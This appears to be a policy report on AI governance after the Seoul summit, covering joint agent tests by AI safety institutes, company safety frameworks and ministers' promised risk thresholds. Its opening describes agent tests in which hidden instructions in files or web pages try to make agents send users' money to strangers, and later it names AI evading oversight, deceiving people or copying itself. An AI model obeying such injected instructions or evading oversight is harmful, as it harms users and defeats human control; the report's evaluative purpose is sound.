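The tasks were of three types. Some were plainly malicious, and an agent passed only if it refused. In others, an innocent task led the agent to a file or web page with a hidden instruction, perhaps to send the user's money to a stranger, and the agent had to do the task without obeying the instruction. The rest were innocent but easy to handle badly. For instance, an agent might have to post a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

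The larger model passed about 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and averaged 46%. The smaller one passed 14% to 35% and averaged 23%. Even the highest of these scores was below the lowest category score in the second test, where the models only had to answer questions. Overall, the models did slightly better in English, but only because of the larger model's results.

These scores reflect incompetence as well as danger, so they are less alarming than they look. An agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or could not operate a tool, and in English about 30% of the innocent tasks broke down during execution. The test itself caused some failures. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, the tool would fail. Singapore also ran each combination of model and language only once, so chance may explain some of the differences between languages.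 Outsiders cannot repeat the test because the models are anonymous.

The results on automated marking are more useful than the scores for models from 2025, and should stay relevant longer. Institutes increasingly use one AI model to judge another, because human marking is slow and expensive. In this test, two further models judged each run, and human markers then checked it. The better judge disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The true rates of disagreement may be higher, since the human markers could see the models' verdicts as they worked.

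The automated judges were usually too lenient. In one task, a user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classed the request as harmless. Their ratings differed from people's most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An institute that relied on automated marking would tend to overestimate a model's safety, and might not notice the error in a language that none of its staff can read. The best practical reason for having a network is that no single institute employs native speakers of all nine languages.

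#### Three teams, one test

The cybersecurity strand better tested whether separate institutes could reproduce each other's work. The UK institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia each tested two open-source models on 40 professional-level hacking puzzles from Cybench and 79 coding tasks. They began with identical settings and ten attempts per task to make sure their systems matched. Each team then changed one setting at a time, such as the randomness of the model's answers, the amount of text it could use or the tools it had. If a small change moved the score a lot, two institutes could disagree about a model simply because they had set up their tests differently.

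The teams also read transcripts to find out why agents failed. Some failures came from the model's behavior, such as giving up or repeating the same fruitless step, and others came from problems in the test environment, such as missing or incorrect files, which could make a model look less capable than it was. The teams used the American institute's version of Cybench, although that institute did not take part.

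#### Who ran the models

Members shared the work unevenly. Adan and colleagues found that in every exercise, the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any of the three exercises. Kenya's part grew from marking answers in Kiswahili to writing new tasks, but Singapore ran those tasks and scored them with its own instruments. Canada is a rich country, so money alone cannot explain the pattern, and the documents do not show whether either country wanted a larger part. The members also tested models in Hindi and Telugu without the involvement of any Indian institution.

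This division affects how well the work would survive losing a member. The United States helped lead the first test but was absent from the third, which went ahead because Singapore and the UK could run models themselves. A member that has only done translation and marking could not easily replace them.

The three tests appeared within nine months. Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, found no published exercise after July 2025. Members may have tested models together in private, but the public series seems to have stopped.

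### Losing the word "safety"

The British and American institutes and the international network all changed their names in 2025. In February, the month of the Paris summit, the UK government renamed its office the AI Security Institute. In June, the US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The American institute was easy for a new administration to change because no law specifically protected it. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had joined a letter in October 2024 urging Congress to pass such a law, according to CSIS.

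Both offices continued to examine models under their new names. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes their work with OpenAI and Anthropic to find and fix weaknesses in the companies' systems. Geo News' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reports that the three companies agreed in May 2026 to give the American office early access to new models. The Trump administration had wanted to change the office's emphasis without ending its testing.

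In December 2025, after the San Diego meeting, the Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. Officials attributed the change to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. As coordinator, the UK helps to shape the members' work on measurement. The role gives the Network a named office to follow up on unfinished work, which it had formally lacked, but the announcement set out no budget, staff or term for the role.

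The new name could be read as a retreat. The trade publication MLex noted the missing word in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). In their 2024 mission statement, the members said they wanted to understand the risks of advanced AI and minimise harm. The British announcement a year later does not contain the word "risk" and is about trust, adoption, jobs and business opportunities. A network for measurement could in principle spend its time measuring how well chatbots serve customers and still fit its name.

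The members may instead have dropped the word "safety" to keep the United States in the network. Vice President Vance had dismissed AI safety in Paris. His government then removed the word from its own institute's name, and the next month that institute was absent from the third joint test. "Measurement" and "evaluation" describe work that an office for standards and innovation can defend to its superiors. The official announcement does not give this reason, but it is a plausible inference from the timing.

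The two readings are compatible, since the network may have retreated from its earlier language to keep the United States as a member. The work changed less than the name. The third test, five months before San Diego, was already about measurement, and it still covered fraud, leaks and hacking. It is harder to establish what the network gained from the change, because the United States is listed as a member for both San Diego and the 2026 meeting in Seoul, but there has been no new joint test for it to join.

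### The Seoul guidance of 2026

When the Network returned to Seoul in 2026, its members completed their first best-practice document. It gives advice to third-party evaluators, the growing number of firms and non-profits that test AI systems for others. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers four subjects:

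1. Deciding what an evaluation is for, and choosing suitable tests.
2. Making results comparable, through matching settings and scoring rules.
3. Improving "capability elicitation", which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A tester who does this badly will report that a model lacks a dangerous ability when it has only failed to show it.
4. Running the tests, with proper logs and methods for finding faults.

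The second and fourth subjects are close to the lessons of the joint tests, where mismatched methods and broken tools had distorted results, and in that sense the document builds on those exercises. It also partly fulfils the promise members made in San Francisco to work towards common best practices for testing.

The members also designed the guidance to complement NIST AI 800-2, a publication of the US standards agency that houses the American institute. This fits the idea that the US government finds technical standards the easiest part of the Network's work to support.

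Three members published essays alongside the document. Singapore's institute explained how to test a complete AI system, including the tools and data around the model. Canada's argued for being as open as possible about methods while withholding details that could help someone build a weapon or break a model's safeguards. France's advised evaluators with little time or money to first ask what decision a test will inform, and to start with light tests before paying for deeper ones.

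The document is voluntary guidance for evaluators rather than AI developers. It can help an institute test a model well but not obtain one. The members plan further guidance, particularly on agents.

### Access to American models

The UK institute tests many of the most advanced models before their release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities this way. But it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and only new legislation could give it one. Its testing therefore depends on the goodwill of the companies and, as became clear in 2026, of the US government.

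In June, Washington temporarily cut off foreign users from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Britain asked for an exemption but did not get one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that by early September Anthropic had declined to give the UK institute its latest model, Mythos 5.1, and that this led to fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier AI. Anthropic had announced that the model was available only to a set of American organisations.

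On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. The request was meant to ensure that American systems were secure before partners received them, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said it was made "because they're American companies" and described it as existing policy for every new frontier model.

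The request is reasonable in one respect. A model that is very good at finding software flaws endangers anyone who has not fixed theirs, so a government may want to repair its own systems before anyone else has the model. But the UK institute is a close ally's security office, and its staff had been receiving such models for years. A delay also makes testing before release much less useful, because the company may launch the model before the testers see it.

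On 11 October, Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models, Telegraph says* that the administration had dropped the request. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that testing before release would continue. Narayan had lobbied for the change, according to the *Telegraph*, and credited a recent summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and technology executives together. According to Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, Narayan was asked whether the deal would last and said that a country dependent on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

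Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days until access returned, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption began earlier for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was already withholding on 9 September.

Observers disagree about how serious the episode was. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, had already described the withholding of Mythos 5.1 as only the start. He called any British AI strategy that relied on the institute beyond the next two years "unserious", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. He reasoned that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Cavanaugh and Camilleri are more hopeful about the institute but agree that it can no longer count on access. They want it to do more work that does not depend on unreleased models, such as maintaining its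 Inspect software and supporting British testing firms.

The quick reversal counts against the most pessimistic view. Britain's institute is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, so Britain had something to offer, and American officials evidently decided that excluding it was not worth the dispute. But most members of the Network have less money, fewer testers and weaker ties to Washington, so a Kenyan or Canadian minister making the same request might wait much longer for an answer.

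The Network could do little to resolve the dispute. One member had asked companies to withhold their models from another member, the Network's coordinator, and this did not violate the mission statement. The Network had no complaint procedure and no shared right of access to models, so the two governments settled the matter between themselves. A permanent secretariat could have called a meeting, but only a law or a binding agreement could have obliged anyone to hand over the models.

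Even if Washington insists on testing a new model first, the American office could share its findings with the other nine members. The mission statement lists sharing the results of national tests among the Network's plans, but requires it only "as appropriate".

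## Company safety frameworks due by the Paris summit

Government institutes can test a model, but they cannot stop a company from building or releasing it. At Seoul, the British and South Korean governments persuaded sixteen AI companies to agree to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary pledges. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris. A safety framework explains how a company will measure the severe risks of its models and what it will do if those risks grow too large, including when it would stop building or releasing a model.

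### What the companies signed

Nine of the first sixteen signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Zhipu AI from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Four more joined later: 01.AI and MiniMax from China, and Magic and Nvidia from the United States. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), officials added more names to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

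AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), from an archive of AI policy documents, preserves the full text. It has eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes:

1. Companies identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models (paragraphs I to V).
2. They are accountable for doing so, and assign roles and resources to the work (VI).
3. They are suitably open about it with outsiders, including governments (VII and VIII).

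Most of the commitments come under the first outcome. A company must assess risks before it deploys a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and explain how it chose them. It must describe the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds and the steps it will follow if a model reaches one. Companies may define a threshold by a model's capabilities, estimated risk or other factors, but it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed it.

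Many frameworks rest on "if-then commitments", as Bengio and his colleagues call them in the 2026 edition of their Report. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, collected examples in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). If an Anthropic model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the company had to strengthen its defences against misuse and theft of the model.

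The boldest promise, in paragraph IV, is that "in the extreme" a company will not develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risks below its thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model stays below them. The text also allows companies to change their approaches to everything in paragraphs I to VIII if they publicly give their reasons, so a company could argue that it may abandon even the promise in paragraph IV.

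Early reactions were positive but cautious. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a commentary posted at the time, called the pledge about the best available short of every company adopting a specific policy. It also pointed out that the text could not settle where the thresholds should be, and that a company might publish a nearly meaningless framework without people noticing.

### A due date at another host's summit

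The companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would have safety frameworks "by the upcoming AI Summit in France", so the deadline would apply even if France did not adopt the promise or put it on the summit's programme. No law bound the companies to the date, but their executives would be in Paris alongside officials and journalists who could ask about any missing frameworks.

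Some companies seemed to welcome the prospect. In *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the UK government press release announcing the pledges, Inflection co-founder Reid Hoffman said he looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" with other companies at the French summit, but Inflection never published one.

The text assigns nobody to check whether companies comply and sets out no procedure for a missed deadline. Paragraph VIII asks companies only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess their adherence. The British government kept the list of signatories on its website, but the page's update log does not record which companies produced a framework. Asked by a journalist when it would push for mandatory commitments, the responsible department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves", according to Computer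 Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

There was already some reason to worry that companies would not keep the Seoul promise. Four large developers had agreed at Bletchley Park to let the British institute test models before release, but Computer Weekly noted a report from April 2024 that three of them had not yet done so. The Seoul promise was much easier for outsiders to check, because anyone can look for a document on a company's website, while only the company and the institute know whether testers received a model. Non-profits could therefore do part of a secretariat's work. METR kept a public list of frameworks, although it was not disinterested, having introduced the idea of such documents in 2023. Companies and researchers could also discuss frameworks at a conference in San Francisco in November 2024.

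### The count at the deadline

When the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025, nine of the twenty signatories had probably published a safety framework. Three more were borderline cases, two had published something else, and six had published nothing.

| Company | First framework | Position around the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Published before Seoul |
| OpenAI | 2023 | Published before Seoul |
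| Google DeepMind | By May 2024 | Published before Seoul |
| Magic | Probably by September 2024 | Published between Seoul and Paris |
| Naver | Probably by early February 2025 | Published between Seoul and Paris |
| Meta | By 8 February 2025 | Published between Seoul and Paris |
| Microsoft | By 8 February 2025 | Published between Seoul and Paris |
| G42 | By 8 February 2025 | Published between Seoul and Paris |
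| Amazon | About 9 February 2025 | Published between Seoul and Paris |
| Cohere | February 2025 | On time or slightly late |
| Nvidia | By March 2025 | On time or slightly late |
| xAI | August 2025 | Draft only, in February |
| IBM | None | Summary of existing practices |
| Samsung Electronics | None | Framework for AI on devices |
| Zhipu AI | Disputed | Nothing |
| 01.AI | None | Nothing |
| Inflection AI | None | Nothing |
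| MiniMax | None | Nothing |
| Mistral AI | None | Nothing |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None | Nothing |

There is no official register of the frameworks, so their dates come from scattered documents, and some are approximate. METR's *Published company policies* dates the first version of Anthropic's framework, and OpenAI said in the Seoul press release that it had adopted its own the year before. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four published frameworks that September. The fourth was almost certainly Magic's, which comes next on METR's list.

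The days just before the summit are harder to reconstruct. A list from METR dated 8 February includes Meta, Microsoft, G42 and Amazon, but METR may have edited it later. The list also includes xAI, and the copy of xAI's draft that METR linked to in March has 20 February in its file name. The name of Amazon's file ends in "2-7-final-2-9", which suggests that Amazon was still making final changes the day before the summit.

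Several of the companies that missed the deadline had ties to a summit host. Mistral is the best-known AI company in France, which hosted the Paris summit. The Technology Innovation Institute is in the United Arab Emirates, which plans to host the 2028 summit.

### Why published counts differ

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with frameworks and six with nothing. It leaves IBM and Samsung out of the twelve and puts them in a separate note, because IBM only summarised how it already governed AI and Samsung wrote about AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports eight failures among the twenty signatories, which matches METR's figures if IBM and Samsung are counted as failures.

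Other counts use stricter criteria for content. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog, graded only the original sixteen signatories and announced nine days after the deadline that ten had not fully kept the promise. Meta and xAI were among the ten, although both had published something. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, cited the same tracker in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) and reported that six companies fully met the commitments, four partly met them and six fell short. This result is compatible with the count of twelve of twenty, which includes companies that published a document, whatever it contained.

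The counts conflict over Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) recorded the company's framework as published and partly implemented, while METR and other researchers found no framework. The Institute's ratings draw partly on companies' answers to a survey, which may explain the difference. A promise to publish is of little use to outsiders who cannot find the document, so METR's count is the better guide here.

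### Would the companies have published anyway?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had safety frameworks before the Seoul summit, and Magic probably published its framework before it signed the Commitments. For these companies, the Commitments turned a practice they had chosen into a promise to governments, but did not cause them to publish their first frameworks.

The evidence that the deadline influenced companies comes from Meta, Microsoft, G42, Amazon, Cohere, Nvidia and xAI, whose available framework dates all fall close to the Paris summit. The second key update to Bengio's Report, which the UK government published in November 2025, noted that companies had announced over half of the frameworks in 2025. METR's updated *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from December, lists the same twelve companies as the March version, so no company had joined the list in nine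 months. If companies had been responding to a general trend or to pressure from customers, new frameworks would probably have appeared throughout the year.

The political timing also makes the deadline look effective. Five of the seven companies are American, and they could easily have dropped the promise under a new US administration that was dismissive of AI safety. They published anyway, though xAI published only a draft.

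The deadline probably determined when most of the seven companies published and, for a few of the smaller ones, whether they published at all. It had no visible effect on the six companies that ignored it. Companies that already planned to write a framework were more likely to sign at Seoul, so the signatories are not a representative sample of the industry. The larger companies would also have soon needed similar documents under the coming European rules on general-purpose AI. Neither factor explains why so many frameworks appeared in February.

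### What was in the frameworks

The Midas Project graded the companies against the Seoul promise. Anthropic received the highest mark, a B-, and six companies received an F. The graders found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete even in the better frameworks.

The most detailed study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), judged the twelve frameworks by a different standard, risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each company from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A firm promise ("we will") scored higher than a loose one ("we may consider"). Two researchers gave the first scores, each for different groups of criteria, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

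The table shows their overall scores and METR's December 2025 findings on whether each framework included conditions for halting a model's deployment and its development. The companies had promised both kinds of conditions at Seoul.

| Company | Overall score | Halts deployment | Halts development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | 24% | Yes | Yes |
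| Meta | 21% | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | 18% | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | 18% | Yes | No |
| xAI | 16% | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | 16% | No | Yes |
| Magic | 11% | No | Yes |
| Naver | 10% | Yes | No |
| Cohere | 8% | No | No |

Only six of the twelve frameworks, those of the highest-scoring companies, contained both parts of the boldest promise. The same six had both in METR's March version. Cohere's framework had neither and dealt mainly with risks to the company's business customers, such as malware and insecure code.

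The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. Aviation has had decades of accidents to learn from, and Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would still have scored only 54%, though that is three times the median of 18%. The researchers also graded the frameworks rather than the companies' conduct, so a careful company whose framework lacked detail would score badly. Their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write G42's framework, which came third.

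Several of the companies' lowest scores were on things they had specifically promised at Seoul. They had promised thresholds that someone could check, but every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". They had promised explicit processes, but most used phrases like "may consider" for decisions as serious as a pause and did not make clear who had the final say. They had also promised to assign roles, but the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%.

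The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) graded a different group of companies and reached a similar view of the leaders. It gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ each for their safety frameworks, Meta and xAI a D+, and Z.ai a D-. It gave an F to DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese companies that had not signed at Seoul. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies had made a domestic pledge in December 2024 that closely resembled the Seoul text. More companies had thus made commitments like those at Seoul than had published frameworks.

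### Paris and the following year

The French organisers had a dozen new documents to work with but apparently did very little with them. The Paris declaration did not assess whether the companies had kept their promises, and according to Ó hÉigeartaigh, the frameworks were discussed off site. MLex described the companies' responses as patchy. Two months later, Wilhelm (2025) observed in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* that speakers in Paris had stressed AI's benefits over its risks, and considered the future of the pledges an open question.

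Companies that missed the deadline faced no visible penalty at the summits. For example, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, gave a keynote speech in New Delhi a year later, according to Fortune.

Companies that had published frameworks kept revising them. Some revisions filled gaps, as when Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers, but others removed promises. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and that Grok 4, which the company released in July 2025, had hacking abilities that exceeded them. The final framework, released in August, dropped those thresholds. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual public summary of a model's test results, although it had committed to sharing such results.

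The Seoul text allowed companies to revise their frameworks, but only if they gave their reasons publicly. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker without clear justification, and that without change logs outsiders could not easily tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat. Weakening a commitment without clear justification is a clearer breach of the Seoul text than most of the vague language in the frameworks, and a secretariat could have written to the companies about it.

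Anthropic, the company with the best grades, made the largest change. In February 2026, it issued version 3.0 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Anthropic to reverse this decision. In November 2026, the organisers of a public statement against the company cited the decision, The Next Web reported. METR's list shows four later versions of the policy, up to 3.4.

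The Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). These are four of the six companies whose frameworks had contained both halting conditions. The promise demanded little in 2024, when no model came near most of the thresholds. By 2026 the companies had far more capable models and strong competitors, and a pause would have set them back considerably. The practice of publishing by a deadline had survived the change of host and the change of government in Washington, but the promise to pause, which was central to the documents, was much less durable.

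### From promise to law

While companies loosened their pledges, legislators required some of them to have frameworks. Several supporters had expected this at Seoul. Bengio had said in the press release that the voluntary commitment would have to be accompanied by regulation, and Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, had said it would help lay the foundation for domestic rules.

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. Companies can show compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, and signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The Code is more specific than the Seoul text. For each systemic risk, a company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has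 not reached.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that includes their thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law also covers models that a company uses only internally, filling a gap that commentators had noticed in the Seoul text on the first day. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

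| | Seoul Commitments | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have a framework | Companies that signed | Signatories, to show compliance with the AI Act | Large frontier developers |
| Who receives it | The public | EU AI Office | The public |
| Thresholds | Set by each company | Measurable tiers, one not yet reached | Set by each company |
| Penalty for breaking it | None | Legal duties under the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation |

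Unlike the Seoul commitments, these rules impose a lasting duty and have an authority to enforce it. They may also apply to some of the absentees. Mistral could ignore a summit deadline, but it would have legal duties in the EU if its models met the Act's definition of systemic risk.

If a regulator can fine a company for breaking its own framework, the company has a reason to promise less in it. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it rewrote two months later. A company with two documents can keep the legal one modest and treat the other as a statement of intent. But legal deadlines have also prompted companies to write more. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, though these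 sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear decision-makers.

It is hard to say how much the summits contributed to this law. Legislators could have copied the idea from Anthropic or OpenAI, whose frameworks were older than the Seoul text. But the Seoul text and its deadline helped raise the number of companies with frameworks from three to twelve, including most of the large American developers. That probably made it easier for legislators to present frameworks as normal industry practice.

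The American federal government has so far preferred another voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, technology executives met President Trump at the White House and agreed to an accord on what he calls "Super Intelligence". Companies are to set up their own safety controls and submit them to internal and independent external review, according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* (2026). The call for external review goes further than the Seoul text, under which companies only had to explain whether outsiders played any part. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI were among the signatories and that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

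### The New Delhi pledges

India gathered its own set of company promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, in 2026. The minister Ashwini Vaishnaw presented them on 19 February, in a fifteen-minute slot listed in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026). Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta signed, as did the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI, according to Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*.

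The companies voluntarily pledged to publish anonymous, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, to help policymakers understand the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They also pledged to improve the testing of their models in under-represented languages and cultures, especially in the Global South. The second pledge addresses a problem that the institutes' joint tests had exposed.

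The announced pledges do not mention Seoul, safety frameworks or risk thresholds, although all five global companies had signed the earlier Commitments. India had different priorities and no duty to continue another host's work, but it had five of the most important signatories on stage together a year after their frameworks fell due, and it seems not to have asked them for a progress report. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Fortune that people in the corridors had discussed risks from child safety to loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this reached the official outcome. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, thought it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all and hoped they would lead to binding agreements.

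The Indian organisers borrowed the most effective part of the Seoul design, which was to make the next summit the deadline. The companies are to publish their findings on usage by then, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*, so this pledge is due in Geneva in June 2027. Outsiders will be able to check whether the findings appear, as they did with the frameworks. The language pledge will be harder to assess, because a company can claim to have strengthened its testing after almost any improvement.

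## The governments' promise to define severe risks by Paris

On 22 May 2024, the day after the companies' pledges, ministers at the AI Seoul Summit issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). In it, they said they would help work out when the risks of frontier AI become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. They appear never to have published any.

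### What the ministers signed

Ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the EU signed the statement.

| Region | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Europe | France, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, United Kingdom, European Union |
| Americas | Canada, Chile, Mexico, United States |
| Asia and the Pacific | Australia, India, Indonesia, Japan, New Zealand, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea |
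| Middle East and Africa | Israel, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates |

The signatories include every confirmed or announced host of a later summit: France, India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. China took part in the discussions but did not sign, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

The ministers accepted that they had a role in "identifying thresholds" at which the risks of a frontier model would be severe without appropriate safeguards. The companies had also promised to set thresholds, but each company would set its own. Shared government thresholds would have given outsiders a common standard for judging those set by the companies.

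The ministers named two abilities of AI systems that could pose severe risks. One was the ability to "meaningfully assist" non-state actors, such as terrorists, in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The other was a system's ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for example by bypassing safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission.

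Near the end of the text, the ministers say they "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds and define dangerous capabilities, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit. Even if the plan had fully succeeded, it would have produced only proposals, which governments could have rejected. The ministers did not say which country, office or working group would write the proposals.

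The British government described the agreement more boldly, saying in its press notice that countries were agreeing "for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, said that countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe" and that the UK would continue to lead these discussions.

### From Seoul to Paris

The OECD did the first visible work on thresholds. It opened a public consultation on 26 July 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on OECD inquiry into establishing risk thresholds* (2024), and later extended the deadline to 1 October. The OECD's notice, *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, cited the promises made at Seoul, but it went out on behalf of the co-chairs of an OECD expert group, and its stated aim was to inform further research. Its questions included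 which kinds of threshold would be useful and what should happen when a system crossed one.

The OECD and its partners also surveyed experts that autumn. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 166 of the 379 people invited took part and rated up to 98 statements. The team presented preliminary results to the expert group on 14 November. According to a meeting summary (OECD, 2025), some members questioned when thresholds were suitable. One argument was that thresholds suit cases in which the danger rises sharply beyond some point, as with speed limits for cars, but may not suit others.

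The clearest sign that officials were working on the promise itself comes from the British AI Safety Institute. In *Our First Year*, a post from November 2024, its director and chief technology officer, Ilott and Leung, recalled the agreement at Seoul and wrote that the institute was working with industry, academics and international partners to "flesh out specific thresholds". Yet six months after ministers had accepted a role in setting thresholds, the institute still treated the question of who should set them as open. Its *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* lists "Who should set thresholds and why?" among the questions on which it invited papers for that November's conference on company frameworks.

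Outside experts urged governments to use the Paris summit to work on thresholds. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, wanted them to agree on when a model needs testing before release. CFG's *AI risk thresholds*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposed that governments adopt interim thresholds in words and refine them into numbers later. But the promise was already getting less attention. In January 2025, GovAI listed three earlier initiatives that needed progress reports in Paris (the company frameworks, Bengio's Report and the network of institutes) but left out the governments' thresholds.

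On 7 February, three days before the main summit, the OECD and the British institute held an official side event on thresholds at a university campus outside Paris. Agnes Delaborde, who chaired the summit's working group on safety, gave one of the introductions. The OECD's programme, *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), lists two panels, with speakers from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office and the nuclear and aviation fields. The first panel was called "Why (or why not) thresholds?", a question still far from a proposal that ministers could consider.

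Nothing from that session entered the Paris declaration. Transformer's news report *Leaked* found thresholds "entirely absent" from a draft dated 30 January, which had no plan for developing them later. The version circulated to EU governments on 7 February, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), also lacked both, as did the final text. In those two texts, the line on earlier voluntary commitments came closest to addressing thresholds.

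The public material of the British government, the OECD and the Paris summit contains no joint draft by governments. Officials may have exchanged one privately, but companies and researchers could not have used or criticised it.

### Turning a phrase into a threshold

The ministers' task was harder than it might seem. Aviation has the kind of threshold they might have wanted. American regulators limit the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely to one in a billion per flight-hour, according to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of the Paris side event. At that rate, airlines flying 100 million hours a year would expect one such failure about every ten years. Engineers can use this number because they have long records of how parts fail and know how many hours planes fly.

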